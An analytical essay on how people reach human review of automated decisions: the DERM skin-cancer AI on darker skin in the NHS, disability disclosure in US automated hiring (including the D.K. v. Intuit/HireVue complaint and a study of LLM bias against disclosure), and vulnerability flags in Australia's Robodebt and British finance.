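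A second read can't correct DERM's false alarms, because it applies only to the lesions DERM clears. In *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology*, Thomas and colleagues (2023), who all work for or advise Skin Analytics, reported on DERM at hospitals in Birmingham and West Suffolk. They had final diagnoses for 94 lesions on type 5 and 6 skin. DERM flagged the only cancer among them and cleared 39 (44%) of the 88 benign lesions. About two thirds of the 94 had gone through a newer version of DERM, which cleared over 70% of benign lesions across all skin types, while the older version cleared 41% to 49%. At those rates, DERM should have cleared about 65% of the 88. Chance would rarely produce a gap that large, although the mix of lesions may have differed.

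Skin Analytics says there is no evidence that DERM performs worse on black or brown skin, and NHS England considers its performance in this group similar to that in the wider population. NICE's committee replied that there was still little data. The *Equality impact assessment* adds that the committee saw no new data on this during the consultation.

NICE's draft guidance recommended DERM for research only. Skin Analytics objected that delay would hurt Black and Asian patients too, because they already fare worse under the current system. The urgent pathway finds 67.3% of skin cancers diagnosed in White patients, but only 60.6% of those in Asian patients and 48.9% of those in Black patients. The rest are found through slower routes, and the company argued that DERM would free dermatologists to shorten those queues. NICE's final guidance allows general use, with the extra review as a precaution.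 Nobody yet knows whether people with black or brown skin are an affected group.

### How often second readers disagree

In Birmingham and West Suffolk, a consultant dermatologist working with Skin Analytics checked every discharge DERM proposed, whatever the patient's skin type. The second reader overturned between 36% and 49% of the proposals, depending on the hospital and the version of DERM. NICE gives the range as 40% to 50%.

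Across both hospitals and both versions, second readers overturned 1,317 of 3,344 proposed discharges. Hospital dermatologists then discharged 476 of those patients. Twelve of the overturned cases were skin cancer, all from the older version. With the newer version, second readers overturned 734 of 1,783 proposals and found no cancers. Thomas and colleagues concluded that hospitals could drop the second read for low-risk lesions.

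The newer version missed nothing in 1,783 cases, but it may still miss some cancers. A clinician at a trust that had put more than 12,000 patients through DERM told NICE of six missed cancers since April 2022, three of them early melanomas. The clinician also said that the trust's pathways without AI had missed or delayed more than six in eight months.

### Who records skin type

The routing rule can work only if the patient's record includes a skin type. In Birmingham and West Suffolk, the photographer or healthcare assistant assessed skin type with the patient, and recording it was optional. West Suffolk staff recorded it for all but one of 1,351 lesions. In Birmingham, the field was blank for 62.7% of lesions under the older version and 34.9% under the newer one. The blanks didn't affect anyone's care at the time, because every proposed discharge got a second read.

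According to Skin Analytics' *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care*, the company's platform can automatically send patients with skin types 5 and 6 to a clinician if DERM would otherwise discharge them. Review then no longer depends on patients disclosing anything, but it still depends on staff recording skin type, the platform routing the case and a clinician reviewing it. If staff left skin type blank for 34.9% of patients and the platform treated a blank as "not type 5 or 6", at most about 65% of the patients who should get this review would get it, assuming staff record dark skin as often as light skin. If a blank triggered a review instead, all of them would be covered, but more than a third of all proposed discharges would go to a clinician.

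Birmingham's figures suggest that staff may have left the skin type field blank more often for patients with the darkest skin. Types 5 and 6 made up 1.6% of the lesions with a recorded type in the earlier period and 3.6% in the later one, when staff filled in the field more often. The share of type 4 barely changed. The rise could instead reflect a different mix of patients, but if it doesn't, the data were missing not at random. Thomas and colleagues had not collected ethnicity, which might have helped show which explanation is right. NICE now wants both ethnicity and skin type recorded.

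At least someone can go back and fill in these blanks, because the photographs show the patient's skin.

Reviewing this group is also cheap. Skin Analytics estimates that its platform would reroute 2–4% of patients, and it charges £17 for a second read by its own dermatologist. For a hospital with 10,000 urgent referrals a year, these second reads would cost at most £6,800. The company estimates that such a hospital would spend about £60,000 on second reads for everyone DERM would discharge.

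NHS England described a similar arrangement to NICE, in which the hospital's own dermatologists review the images of every patient with type 5 or 6 skin. However, Skin Analytics tells hospitals that NICE's condition is "guidance only" and that they can consider it locally. A hospital could therefore record skin type perfectly and still decide not to use it for routing.

### "Black or brown skin" and types 5 and 6

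The Fitzpatrick scale classifies skin by how it reacts to the sun. According to NICE's *Equality considerations*, type 1 skin always burns and never tans, while type 3 sometimes burns mildly and tans evenly. Type 6 never burns. A photographer can see how dark a patient's skin is but has to ask whether it burns, so the record still depends partly on what the patient says. A patient who has always kept out of the sun may not know.

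NICE's 2025 recommendation refers to "black or brown skin" without defining it. Soon after the recommendation was published, Skin Analytics founder Daly, in *NICE recommends DERM for early use within the NHS*, described the term as covering Fitzpatrick types 5 and 6. In March 2026 NICE adopted the same definition in its *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI) technologies* (2025), which sets out what data the company must collect. The recommendation still uses the original phrase.

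The difference matters for people with type 4 skin, which is often light brown. NICE's committee counted types 1 to 3 as white skin and types 5 and 6 as brown or black, so type 4 was in neither group. Skin Analytics says it has mainly evaluated DERM on types 1 to 4 and advises caution with the others. The lesions studied in Birmingham and West Suffolk included 280 on type 4 skin and 94 on types 5 and 6 combined. A patient with light brown skin might reasonably think NICE's words apply to them, but the platform would let DERM discharge them without review.

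Different ways of measuring skin colour also identify different people. *Comparison of methods for characterizing skin pigment diversity*, published in the *British Journal of Dermatology*, applied several methods to one group of people. Of these, 23% counted as dark if the test was whether they identified as Black or African American, but only 7% did under a strict cut-off based on light reflected from the skin. Skin colour also varied widely within each self-reported racial category. So when Skin Analytics points out that 3.3% of urgent skin cancer patients are Black or Asian and that 3.5% of DERM's patients have type 5 or 6 skin, the similar percentages don't show that these are the same kinds of patients.

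Clinical experts advised NICE that studies should use spectrophotometry, which measures pigment from reflected light, instead of the Fitzpatrick scale. According to NICE's *Update information*, NICE revised its text on the method in March 2026 after feedback on clinical practice. The evidence plan accepts Fitzpatrick type or another validated scale. Spectrophotometry would reduce disagreement between photographers, but someone would still have to choose a cut-off, and people with skin just lighter than it would still not get a review.

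### Refusing the software

Patients can also reach a dermatologist by refusing DERM. They don't need to give a reason or have a particular skin type on record. NHS England told NICE that at one trust where DERM worked without a second read, 99.95% of patients had consented, so only about one in 2,000 refused.

Another clinician told NICE that many patients arrive without fully understanding the pathway, despite good leaflets. Patients who don't know how little evidence there is for their skin colour have little reason to refuse. NHS England has written a template consent form and leaflets, and NICE asks for plain language and translations.

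Some patients also go to a dermatologist because of where their lesion is, whatever the record says about their skin type. DERM can't assess lesions on the palms, on the soles or under the nails, where people with darker skin are most likely to develop melanoma. But staff have to notice that a lesion is unsuitable for DERM. One clinician warned NICE that healthcare assistants may not recognise an ulcerated lesion, which DERM shouldn't assess either.

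### How review produces the missing evidence

When DERM discharges a patient without a second read, nobody makes a diagnosis to compare with DERM's. A missed cancer is found only if the patient seeks help again, which may be years later or at another hospital. Reviewing every proposed discharge in a group gives each case a human opinion, and the overturned cases get a further examination and sometimes a biopsy. DERM's decision is also recorded, so the company can estimate how DERM would have performed by itself, without discharging anyone in the group on DERM's decision alone. Because every patient with a recorded type of 5 or 6 gets the review, the results don't depend on which of them chose to come forward.

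*Real-world performance of a CE Class III Artificial Intelligence*, by McLauchlan, Jacklin and colleagues at Skin Analytics, used this approach for patients of all skin types. The study covered 150,854 patients seen between December 2023 and November 2025. A dermatologist reviewed every included lesion, to avoid the bias of checking only some results. Of the lesions that DERM cleared and that had a final diagnosis, 99.5% (99.4% to 99.6%) were free of skin cancer. The paper gives no breakdown by skin type.

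Even a second read on every case leaves some errors undetected. If DERM and the second reader both mistake a cancer for a harmless lesion, nobody takes a biopsy. This is more likely in darker skin if clinicians are less accurate on it, as Skin Analytics says they are. NICE suggests the national cancer registry as a data source, and linking the results to it should reveal some of these cases later. Second readers may also come to trust DERM too much, so NICE suggests that the company track how often the readers disagree with it.

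Skin Analytics complained that NICE never said how much data would be enough. If NICE wanted the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity in this group to start no lower than 95%, DERM would have to detect 72 cancers out of 72, which would take about 5,300 lesions at the cancer rate in the company's sample. One miss would raise the requirement to 110 cancers. Even a system with DERM's overall sensitivity of 96.1% would have only about a 6% chance of detecting 72 in a row. NICE could accept a looser standard, but it would then have to decide how much extra risk of a missed cancer is tolerable in this group.

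Walton and colleagues call the evidence on darker skin "largely absent" and say new studies are urgently needed. Their report came out in February 2026, but they searched the literature in November 2023. In the March 2026 revision, NICE no longer considered it essential to compare DERM's accuracy with that of dermatologists working from photographs. Its committee still can't recommend DERM for routine use without evidence of its accuracy in skin types 5 and 6. NICE and NHS England want the second read to continue until the three years end in 2028.

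## Automated hiring, where a human alternative requires declaring a disability

US employers often can't see that an applicant is deaf or autistic, whereas NHS staff can see the skin colour that should trigger a second reader. Employers also aren't allowed to ask about disability before making a conditional job offer, so the applicant has to start the process by requesting a "reasonable accommodation". This is the US legal term for a change to the usual procedure that gives a disabled person an equal chance. In automated hiring, it could be an interview with a human assessor.

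To get a human alternative, the applicant has to learn that software will assess them, realise that it may misjudge them, and ask in time. The employer then has to agree.

### Rules on notice and alternatives

The Department of Justice's *Algorithms, Artificial Intelligence, and Disability Discrimination in Hiring* explains how the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) applies to hiring technology. Employers must provide the reasonable accommodations that applicants request, unless that would cause undue hardship. The guidance suggests that employers describe the technology, give applicants enough information to decide whether to ask for a change, and make sure that asking doesn't hurt their chances. These suggestions have no legal force of their own, and the department enforces the ADA's employment rules only against state and local governments.

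The EEOC, which oversees private employers, has withdrawn much of its advice. According to *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), a review by the law firm Seyfarth, the agency removed *The ADA and AI* (2022), which discussed how disability law applies to hiring software. The agency also cut the jobs of many of the statisticians and labor economists it needs to bring claims of unintentional discrimination. The National Law Review (2026) found the EEOC's main AI pages still missing on March 21, 2026. The Justice Department's guidance still refers readers to the removed document. Employers have the same duties under the ADA as before, but less guidance on how those duties apply to a particular tool.

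New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) requires employers to notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using an automated tool on them, and to let them request "an alternative selection process or accommodation". The city's rules don't oblige an employer to provide the alternative, as Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) point out in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, though a candidate could easily take the notice for a right to a human assessor. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, tells employers in *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) to include instructions for requesting a reasonable accommodation "under other laws". For a disabled candidate, those are the ADA and similar laws, so requesting an accommodation means disclosing the disability.

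DCWP also lets employers post one general notice on their careers page and start using the tool ten business days later, regardless of when they advertise a particular job. Someone who finds a vacancy a year later may read the notice and be assessed by the tool on the same day.

The city's law also requires a yearly bias audit, but the audit only has to cover sex and race or ethnicity. A tool could reject every deaf candidate without this appearing in the required figures. Auditors can't fill the gap by inferring who is disabled, because DCWP forbids the use of inferred demographic data.

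Colorado will offer something closer to human review without disclosure. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) replaces the state's earlier AI law. The governor signed it on May 14, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Seyfarth's *Colorado Enacts Artificial Intelligence Replacement Law* (2026). Employers must give notice before they use a tool that materially influences a hiring decision, though a prominent public notice is enough. If the decision goes against the applicant, the employer has 30 days to explain the tool's role and the applicant's rights, which include requesting human review without giving a reason.

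The law also sets requirements for human review. The reviewer must be trained, have the authority to overturn the decision, consider the primary evidence, and not default to the software's output, so a manager who simply approves a score would not qualify.

Applicants in Colorado will have the right to ask for human review once they are rejected, so they won't have to predict that a tool will misjudge them. That helps people who have never thought of themselves as disabled. However, employers need only offer the review "to the extent commercially reasonable". An employer that hires 10 people from 2,000 applicants could face 1,990 requests, and the law doesn't define how many reviews would be too many. The state attorney general has until January 1 to adopt detailed rules, and must also enforce the law, because applicants can't sue under it themselves.

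### D.K. v. Intuit and HireVue

In March 2025 a seasonal worker at Intuit, which makes the tax software TurboTax, filed a complaint against the company and HireVue, its interview vendor. The ACLU's *Complaint of Discrimination* identifies her as D.K. She is Deaf and Pawnee and speaks with a deaf accent. By her account, she had worked for Intuit since late 2019 and earned a bonus every year. In 2021 Intuit promoted her to a role helping about 400 tax associates with questions they couldn't answer.

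Intuit knew that D.K. was Deaf, and it had reason to know that speech software could assess her inaccurately. In her first year, a program measured how closely she followed the company's scripts on customer calls. The program misinterpreted her accent and recorded her as departing from them. Her supervisors said they couldn't make it more accurate, and Intuit moved her from phone calls to text chat. In 2023 she joined the company's Accessibility Team and told its chair that HireVue's interviews might exclude disabled applicants. The chair promised to look into it, but D.K. never heard of any action.

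In spring 2024, with her manager's encouragement, D.K. applied to become a Seasonal Manager. Intuit invited her to a HireVue interview, in which applicants record answers to prerecorded questions. The email included an address for technical support but no information about accommodations. D.K. knew how to request them only because she already worked at Intuit.

She requested live captions typed by a trained person. Intuit replied that she could turn on subtitles in HireVue's software, but she found no such option when she started the interview. She had to use her web browser's automatic captions, which made more mistakes, particularly with complicated words. The assessment took about three hours and included about a dozen video questions. In August she received an automated rejection, and a month later she received an email advising her to give "more concise and direct answers" and to "practice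 active listening".

Better captions would have helped D.K. understand the questions but not changed how any software processed her answers. So even if Intuit had granted her request in full, no human assessor would have taken over her case. She was afraid to ask to skip the HireVue interview because Intuit had never offered that and she thought asking would hurt her chances. The formula for review coverage counts her disclosure as a success and the routing step as a failure, since she knew of no rule that would send a deaf applicant to a human interviewer.

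Both companies deny the allegations. HireVue's chief executive, Jeremy Friedman, told the trade publication HR Dive that Intuit "did not use a HireVue AI-based assessment". Intuit said it provides reasonable accommodations to all candidates.

If Friedman is right, the complaint's argument about automated scoring fails. That argument is an inference in any case, because the complaint contains no score or transcript from D.K.'s interview. The ACLU instead cites a study in which several speech recognition systems got about half the words wrong for deaf and hard-of-hearing speakers. D.K. believed that HireVue's software had written the feedback because the email had a certain return address and generic wording. But in an account published by the ACLU of Florida, she also blames "the people interpreting the HireVue results", so Intuit's staff may have played some part. Her claim about the captions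 doesn't depend on who or what judged her answers.

The complaint went to the Colorado Civil Rights Division and the EEOC. Public Justice, one of the groups representing the complainant, gives no outcome on its case page, *D.K. v. Intuit/Hirevue*.

### How language models treated the disability question

D.K. worried that asking for a different process would count against her. *The Impact of Disability Disclosure on Fairness and Bias in LLM-Driven Candidate Selection* (Kamruzzaman and Kim, 2025) tested whether a disclosure counts against applicants when a language model makes the choice. It used a disability question that many employers put on application forms for diversity purposes, which applicants can answer with "yes", "no" or "I do not want to answer".

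In each test, Kamruzzaman and Kim presented a model with three candidates who had the same name, gender and race and differed only in their answer. They told the model that the candidates had similar qualifications, education and experience, and asked it to pick one for a job. The tests covered 320 first names, three wordings of the prompt and 16 occupations, from cashier to data scientist. Kamruzzaman and Kim chose fields in which disabled and non-disabled people have similar employment rates, and shuffled the candidates so that their order wouldn't matter. The experiment used about 102,000 samples on GPT-4o mini, Gemma 2 9B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.2 3B.

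All five models most often picked the candidate who answered "no", and no occupation showed an even split. Mistral and Llama favored candidates who declined to answer over those who answered "yes", while GPT-4o mini did the opposite.

Kamruzzaman and Kim also asked for explanations. One of Mistral's was that the "no" suggested the candidate had built a career without accommodations and might be more self-assured. A model's explanation may not give the real cause of its choice, but stereotypes like this one make applicants reluctant to disclose.

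The experiment doesn't show how much disclosing a disability would hurt a real applicant's chances. When a model has to choose between otherwise identical candidates, even a slight preference can decide the result every time. Real applicants differ in experience and skills, which might outweigh their answer to one question. The five models were also small or older, and employers can now use much more capable systems that may behave differently. A hiring model also shouldn't see the answer, because employers have to keep affirmative action data separate, though applicants can't check whether they do. A request for accommodation is harder to keep separate, because somebody involved in the selection has to act on it.

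Even a modest penalty can make silence the sensible choice. Write *a* for an applicant's chance of passing if they stay silent, *b* for their chance if they disclose but the software still decides, and *h* for their chance with a human assessor. If *r* is the probability that disclosure brings a human assessor, then disclosing improves the applicant's chances when

*r* · *h* + (1 − *r*) · *b* > *a*

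If a human would give the applicant a better chance than the software does after a disclosure, this is the same as *r* > (*a* − *b*) / (*h* − *b*). Suppose the applicant's chance is 30% if they stay silent (*a*), 20% if they disclose but the software still assesses them (*b*), and 50% if a human assesses them (*h*). They should then disclose only if they think their request has more than a one-in-three chance of succeeding. If disclosure carried no penalty, any chance of a human assessor would make it worthwhile.

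Under the same formula, people whom the software treats worst have more reason to disclose. If the two chances with the software are 15% and 10% instead, the required success rate falls to one in eight. This could lead mostly higher-risk applicants to disclose, the pattern that produced the largest gain in the worked population, but applicants seldom know these numbers. D.K. learned that software was mishearing her only because she and her manager looked into one oddly low score.

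A disability may also affect the hiring decision even if the applicant doesn't disclose it. In October 2026 the ACLU asked California's Civil Rights Department to investigate Criteria Corporation over Emotify, a test in which applicants match facial expressions to emotions. The ACLU argues that the test closely resembles diagnostic tests for autism and may screen out qualified autistic people. If so, an autistic applicant who doesn't disclose is offered no alternative to the test, and the employer still receives a score that reflects their autism.

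### Waiting to meet a person

Many of the 20 blind and low-vision technology workers interviewed for *The Accessibility Paradox* waited to disclose their disability until they met someone face to face. They weren't sure how an automated system would treat any mention of disability, and in person they could answer an employer's doubts. A network engineer described managing the interviewer's anxiety by showing confidence and competence. A software developer never calls the helpline many employers offer to people who can't complete an online application, because calling would reveal the developer's blindness.

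A rule that sends applicants to a human only after they disclose a disability doesn't work for these applicants, because they want to meet a human before disclosing. They might still not disclose even if the employer offered more helplines and clearer forms.

Disclosing a disability to a human interviewer is still risky. One worker, now a head of accessibility, disclosed at the end of an interview, and the startled interviewer advised them never to do it again. The study included only people who had worked in the industry, so it can't show how applicants behaved if automated screening kept them out altogether.

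### What job seekers want from the process

Wang and colleagues ran an experiment with a much larger group, 1,919 people looking for work in the United States. Each participant made eight choices, each between two imaginary hiring systems. The researchers randomly varied who made the decision, how often the system wrongly rejected qualified applicants, and whether it offered each of four other features. This let them estimate how much each feature changed the probability that a participant would choose a system.

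| Feature | Compared with | Change in probability of being chosen (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| AI suggests, human decides | AI decides alone | +28.7 |
| AI screens first, human decides on those who pass | AI decides alone | +25.7 |
| Human review after a rejection (appeal) | No appeal | +15.6 |
| Human evaluation available from the start (opt-out) | No opt-out | +12.9 |
| Meaningful explanation | No explanation | +12.8 |
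| Independent bias audit | No audit | +6.8 |
| 10% of qualified applicants wrongly rejected | 30% wrongly rejected | +28.5 |

An effect of 12.9 points means that systems with an opt-out won roughly 56% of their comparisons and systems without one won 44%. Participants saw the opt-out described as "Human option from start", with no mention of a reason or a disability. The experiment didn't test an opt-out that required people to give a reason or declare a disability, so it can't show how much of the preference would remain under that condition. Its results do show that many people without any declared need would like a human alternative, which might worry an employer with few reviewers.

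Participants valued human involvement about as much as a cut in wrongful rejections from 30% to 10%. The value they placed on the appeal, the opt-out and the audit changed by less than 5 points across that range. If they wanted an appeal only to correct mistakes, they should have valued it more when mistakes were common. Wang and colleagues think applicants may partly value the procedure for its own sake, but they also allow that people may trust an appeal less when the system behind it makes many errors.

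These preferences are a poor guide to review coverage. Participants preferred "AI suggests, human decides" to "AI screens first, human decides" by only 3 points, even though a human decides every case in the first design and never sees the applicants the software rejects in the second. For hidden members, this difference in coverage matters more than almost anything else in the table.

The choices were hypothetical, the participants came from an online panel, and the features appeared to have no drawbacks, whereas a real appeal takes time. About 8% of participants doubted that AI hiring was legitimate but still intended to apply to employers that use it, so a steady flow of applications doesn't show that applicants accept the process.

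### Should applicants have to give a reason?

Employers have two good arguments for asking about disability. One applicant may need captions and another more time, and an employer can't provide the right help without knowing which. Reviewers' time is also limited. If anyone can choose a human assessor, people who just expect to do better with one may use up the time that someone like Sasha needs.

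Wanting to provide the right help is a reason to ask what an applicant needs, but not which condition they have. An employer can arrange captions without seeing an audiologist's report. To arrange a human assessor, it only has to know that the applicant wants one.

The strength of the argument about reviewers' time depends on how many people would opt out. Suppose an employer has 2,000 applicants, of whom 100 belong to the affected group. If it requires applicants to disclose a disability to get a human assessor, 30 of the 100 do so. If it asks for no reason, 60 of them request a human assessor, along with 190 of the other 1,900 applicants. The share of the affected group who get a human review doubles from 30% to 60%, but the number of reviews rises from 30 to 250. At 20 minutes each, the extra 220 reviews would take about 73 hours. Most employers with 2,000 applicants could probably spare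 that time, though perhaps not one filling a single low-paid post.

Actual demand could be very different. At the NHS trust where only about one patient in 2,000 refused DERM, the right to refuse cost almost nothing and sent almost nobody to a dermatologist. The preferences in Wang and colleagues' experiment suggest that job applicants may be keener to avoid software. If half of all applicants opted out, the employer would have to rebuild much of the process it bought the software to replace.

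An employer with too few reviewers could let applicants choose whether to give a reason for requesting human review. Say it has time for 125 reviews and receives the 250 requests above. If it held a lottery for all 125 places, about 30 members of the affected group would get a human assessor, the same number as under compulsory disclosure but at four times the cost. If it instead guaranteed a review to the 30 who were willing to disclose and held a lottery for the other 95 places, about 43 members of the group would get one. The employer would have to keep the reasons from whoever makes the hiring decision, or applicants would again face the penalty that deterred them from disclosing.

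The employer would learn more about its software's errors from compulsory disclosure by everyone than from this arrangement, but the law doesn't let it demand the information, and many applicants wouldn't volunteer it. The employer therefore loses little knowledge by dropping the disclosure requirement, and people who want a human assessor but don't want to say why can then choose one.

An opt-out at the start doesn't help applicants who don't realise that the software may mishear or misread them. A review after rejection, as in Colorado's law, gives them a better chance, but they have to ask for that too.

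## Vulnerability flags in Australian welfare and British finance

A job applicant usually discloses a disability for one application. Welfare agencies and banks deal with the same people for years, so they can record a disclosure as a flag on the person's file and handle later cases differently. Australia's Robodebt program was supposed to work this way, and Britain's financial regulator wants banks and insurers to. Neither example requires machine learning. Robodebt applied a fixed arithmetic rule to income records, and many British firms' digital services are ordinary web forms and menus. The routing problem is the same, because a person with no flag on file gets the standard process even if they can't cope with it.

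### How Robodebt raised debts

The Department of Human Services, now Services Australia, ran Centrelink, which pays welfare benefits in Australia. For years the department had compared the income people declared with the income their employers reported to the tax office. A mismatch used to prompt a manual review. In July 2015 the department began turning mismatches into debts on a much larger scale, and in 2016 it moved the process online.

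Benefits depend on a person's income in each fortnight, but the program averaged income over the whole year. Suppose someone earns $26,000 between July and December, then loses the job and claims benefits from January to June, truthfully declaring no income. The program would average the earnings to $1,000 a fortnight, treat $13,000 as undeclared earnings while on benefits, and raise a debt.

The department knew that averaging was inaccurate. Its own analysis in 2014 found that just over 95% of averaged debts differed from the amount staff calculated by hand, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). Before Robodebt, staff rarely used averaging, and usually only when the recipient agreed and other evidence suggested a regular income.

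Recipients could correct the average by supplying their real fortnightly earnings, which left them to disprove the debt. In a 2015 pilot with 2,600 people, about 60% didn't respond to the department, far more than it had assumed. People who didn't reply also distorted the error figures. About 80% of the letters sent between July and December 2016 ended in a debt, and critics called the remaining 20% an error rate. But the 80% could include people whose average was wrong and who never replied to show it.

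In early 2017 the department added a manual step before it calculated a debt from an average. This did little to improve accuracy, because an officer who used the same average got the same wrong answer. According to the counts in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023), about four fifths of the program's 1.15 million reviews were in phases after that change.

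The Robodebt program ended in mid-2020, after the Federal Court found it unlawful. Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, counts 794,000 false debts against 526,000 people. The government had to repay or write off $1.751 billion, and a further settlement in 2025 cost $548.5 million.

### What a vulnerability indicator did

Some Centrelink files carried a "vulnerability indicator". The Wire's *Centrelink widens debt net to include vulnerable Australians* describes the indicators as protection for people with a mental illness or cognitive impairment, people who may be homeless, and others in difficulty. Alan Tudge, the minister in charge of Centrelink, said people with any such indicator "don't get sent these notices". Someone who filed a freedom-of-information request on the website Right to Know quoted him and asked how many people had an indicator.

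The indicator was therefore a routing rule, at least as Tudge described it. It took a case out of the automated process but didn't guarantee that an officer would look at it.

Staff generally add these indicators based on what people tell them. According to the government's response to the Royal Commission, disclosure is usually voluntary, particularly when a person's entitlement doesn't depend on the information. Someone who had never told Centrelink about their depression would have had no indicator unless the agency learned of it another way.

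The indicators were also limited by their purpose, which was to alert staff to problems that might stop someone from meeting "mutual obligations", the tasks, such as job searches and appointments, that many people must complete to keep their payments. They were not designed to protect people from debt letters. A person whose payment involved no such tasks might never have had a reason to discuss their health with Centrelink, and the debt program also pursued people who no longer received benefits. Recommendation 11.2 in the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) is that Services Australia record anything likely to affect a person's ability to deal with a compliance check, whether or not their payment comes with obligations.

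The indicator could be missing even when the department knew about a person's condition. In September 2015 it learned that a recipient, Mr Cauzzo, had anxiety and depression and had reported suicidal thoughts. He later died by suicide after the department had pursued him for a debt. The Royal Commission found that his file should have carried an indicator, and that the department's internal investigation into his case should have noticed it was missing. In the formula for review coverage, this was a failure of recording that more disclosure would not have prevented.

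Accounts conflict over who was protected. Bill Shorten, a minister in the government that set up the Royal Commission, told parliament that homeless people, people fleeing domestic violence and people with intellectual or physical impairments got no extra support when the program began. His speech, in the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, attacked the previous government, but his claim is hard to reconcile with Tudge's assurance. The protection could also be withdrawn. The Wire reported that the department had trialled a version of the debt process on people who had indicators, then paused the trial to make sure it could handle them sensitively.

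Better vulnerability indicators would have spared some people a great deal of distress, but they would not have corrected the debts. The indicators marked people who might struggle to respond, while the false debts came from averaging income, which gives wrong results for people whose earnings vary. A casual worker in perfect health could get a false debt, so the remedy was to stop averaging.

### Indicators that lapsed

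An indicator could also disappear from a file. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes indicators as inconsistently applied and often "lapsed", which left very vulnerable people exposed to the program. Under Recommendation 11.3, Services Australia should remove any feature that lets an indicator expire automatically. Staff should contact the person before removing an indicator, and remove it only if the person or other evidence confirms that the problem is over.

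An expiry date makes some sense if the indicator is meant to excuse someone from appointments during a crisis, because homelessness may end and an old indicator can be wrong or unwelcome. But a debt program that uses annual tax records always concerns an earlier period, and an indicator that was active then may have expired by the time the letter goes out.

When indicators expire, people can lose much of the benefit of disclosing. Suppose 40% of an affected group discloses, staff record every disclosure, and each indicator lapses after a year although the condition continues. If debt letters arrive at random over the three years after disclosure, only a third of those who disclosed will have an active indicator when their letter arrives, so coverage falls from 40% to about 13% of the group. People whose indicators have lapsed may not know they need to disclose again, and on file they look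 like people who never had a problem.

Without automatic expiry, some people who have recovered will keep getting special handling, which takes staff time. That seems a minor drawback compared with sending a debt letter to someone in a mental health crisis because their flag has expired.

### What changed after the Royal Commission

The government accepted recommendations 11.2, 11.3 and 11.4 in November 2023. On 11.2, it warned that agencies may not be able to identify every relevant circumstance themselves, and pointed to a 2021 strategy under which staff are trained to help people disclose safely. Under recommendation 11.4, the agency should work out in advance which vulnerable people a new compliance program will affect and how to deal with them. The government replied that it already consults advocacy groups through several forums.

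Its reply on 11.3 describes how staff record and update people's circumstances but does not mention automatic expiry. Later staff guidance from Services Australia covers one indicator, for homelessness. An officer assesses the file, then updates the indicator if the person is no longer homeless or at risk, extends it, or refers the person for a wellbeing assessment. This adds an officer's judgement to the process, but an indicator that needs extending presumably still has an end date, and the Royal Commission asked for a conversation rather than a file assessment.

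Health information is also scattered. Another page of Services Australia guidance directs staff to several sources, including job capacity reports, a screen called "Circumstances Impacting Compliance" and social work notes, some of which only a social worker may check. An experienced officer can put these together, but an automated rule that reads only one source will treat someone whose condition is recorded in another as having none.

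A more recent failure shows that even a legal duty to consider everybody's circumstances may not be built into the software. Since 2022 Australian law has required officials to consider a job seeker's circumstances before cancelling income support, whether or not the person has an indicator. But in December 2024 the head of the employment department told the Commonwealth Ombudsman that cancellations had been happening automatically, without that step, according to the Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework*.

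Carney thinks the reforms since Robodebt have restored adequate ways for individuals to challenge an automated decision, but have done little to prevent harm across a whole program. A challenge, like a disclosure, requires the person to come forward. Some Robodebt recipients couldn't answer the first letter because of disability or distress.

### How many British customers tell their firms

Australia hasn't published a disclosure rate for Centrelink recipients, but the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial firms, has measured one for those firms' customers. The FCA calls customers vulnerable if their personal circumstances make them especially likely to come to harm, particularly when a firm doesn't take enough care. It groups the causes under poor health, negative life events such as bereavement, low financial resilience, and low capability, for example with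 money or the internet. This is a much broader group than disabled people.

The FCA's *Vulnerability review* (2024), published in March 2025, reports research by the agency Critical Research, which surveyed 1,500 people in March and April 2024, 1,000 of them in vulnerable circumstances. Most respondents came from online panels. Interviewers met others face to face to include people who are offline, have conditions such as poor sight that make the internet hard to use, or live in poorer areas. The researchers weighted the results to match the UK adult population and also held 20 long telephone interviews.

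In the FCA's *Vulnerable customers encouraged to open up to firms* (2025), 42% of vulnerable customers had disclosed their circumstances or needs to a financial firm, made up of 19% who said the firm had encouraged them and 22% who felt it was necessary. These are shares of all vulnerable customers, so a little under half of those who disclosed said they were encouraged.

The disclosure rate for a typical firm must be lower, because the survey asked whether people had *ever* told *any* provider. Someone who told their bank about a bereavement ten years ago counts as having disclosed, even if they never told their insurer or pension company. If every customer used four firms and the 42% had each told only one of them, the average firm would have heard from 10.5% of its vulnerable customers.

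Telling a firm doesn't always change anything either. Among those who had disclosed, 74% agreed that the firm asked the right questions, 57% felt it cared and 58% said it made changes. So only about 24% of all vulnerable customers had told a firm and seen a change as a result. The change might have been larger print or a kinder phone call, so the share who got a human to reconsider an automated decision is probably much smaller.

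Bridget and Marcus both count as people who disclosed. Bridget, one of the 20 interviewees, is blind, but her financial firms keep asking her to read out reference numbers. They eventually make adjustments but never remember them for the next call. Marcus told his lender he had lost his job and felt pressure to keep paying as if nothing had happened.

### Why the others stay silent

The FCA published five reasons people gave for not disclosing: embarrassment (37%), not wanting to be treated differently (24%), fear of a worse deal (23%), not knowing the firm would help (19%) and worries about security (16%). People could give more than one.

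These percentages cover only the 438 people who weren't comfortable explaining their situation to a firm, some of whom may have disclosed anyway. Of the 1,000 vulnerable customers, 583 had not disclosed, so the percentages leave out at least 145 people who stayed silent. Those people may have been comfortable disclosing but seen no reason to.

The long interviews suggest that people often don't disclose because they see no reason to. Louise has never told a firm about her heart condition because "it's got nothing to do with them". Interviewees tended to disclose only when their circumstances directly affected a product, as with Marcus's loan, or when they could see how telling the firm would help. A survey question about discomfort is likely to miss people like Louise, and so make embarrassment look more important than it is.

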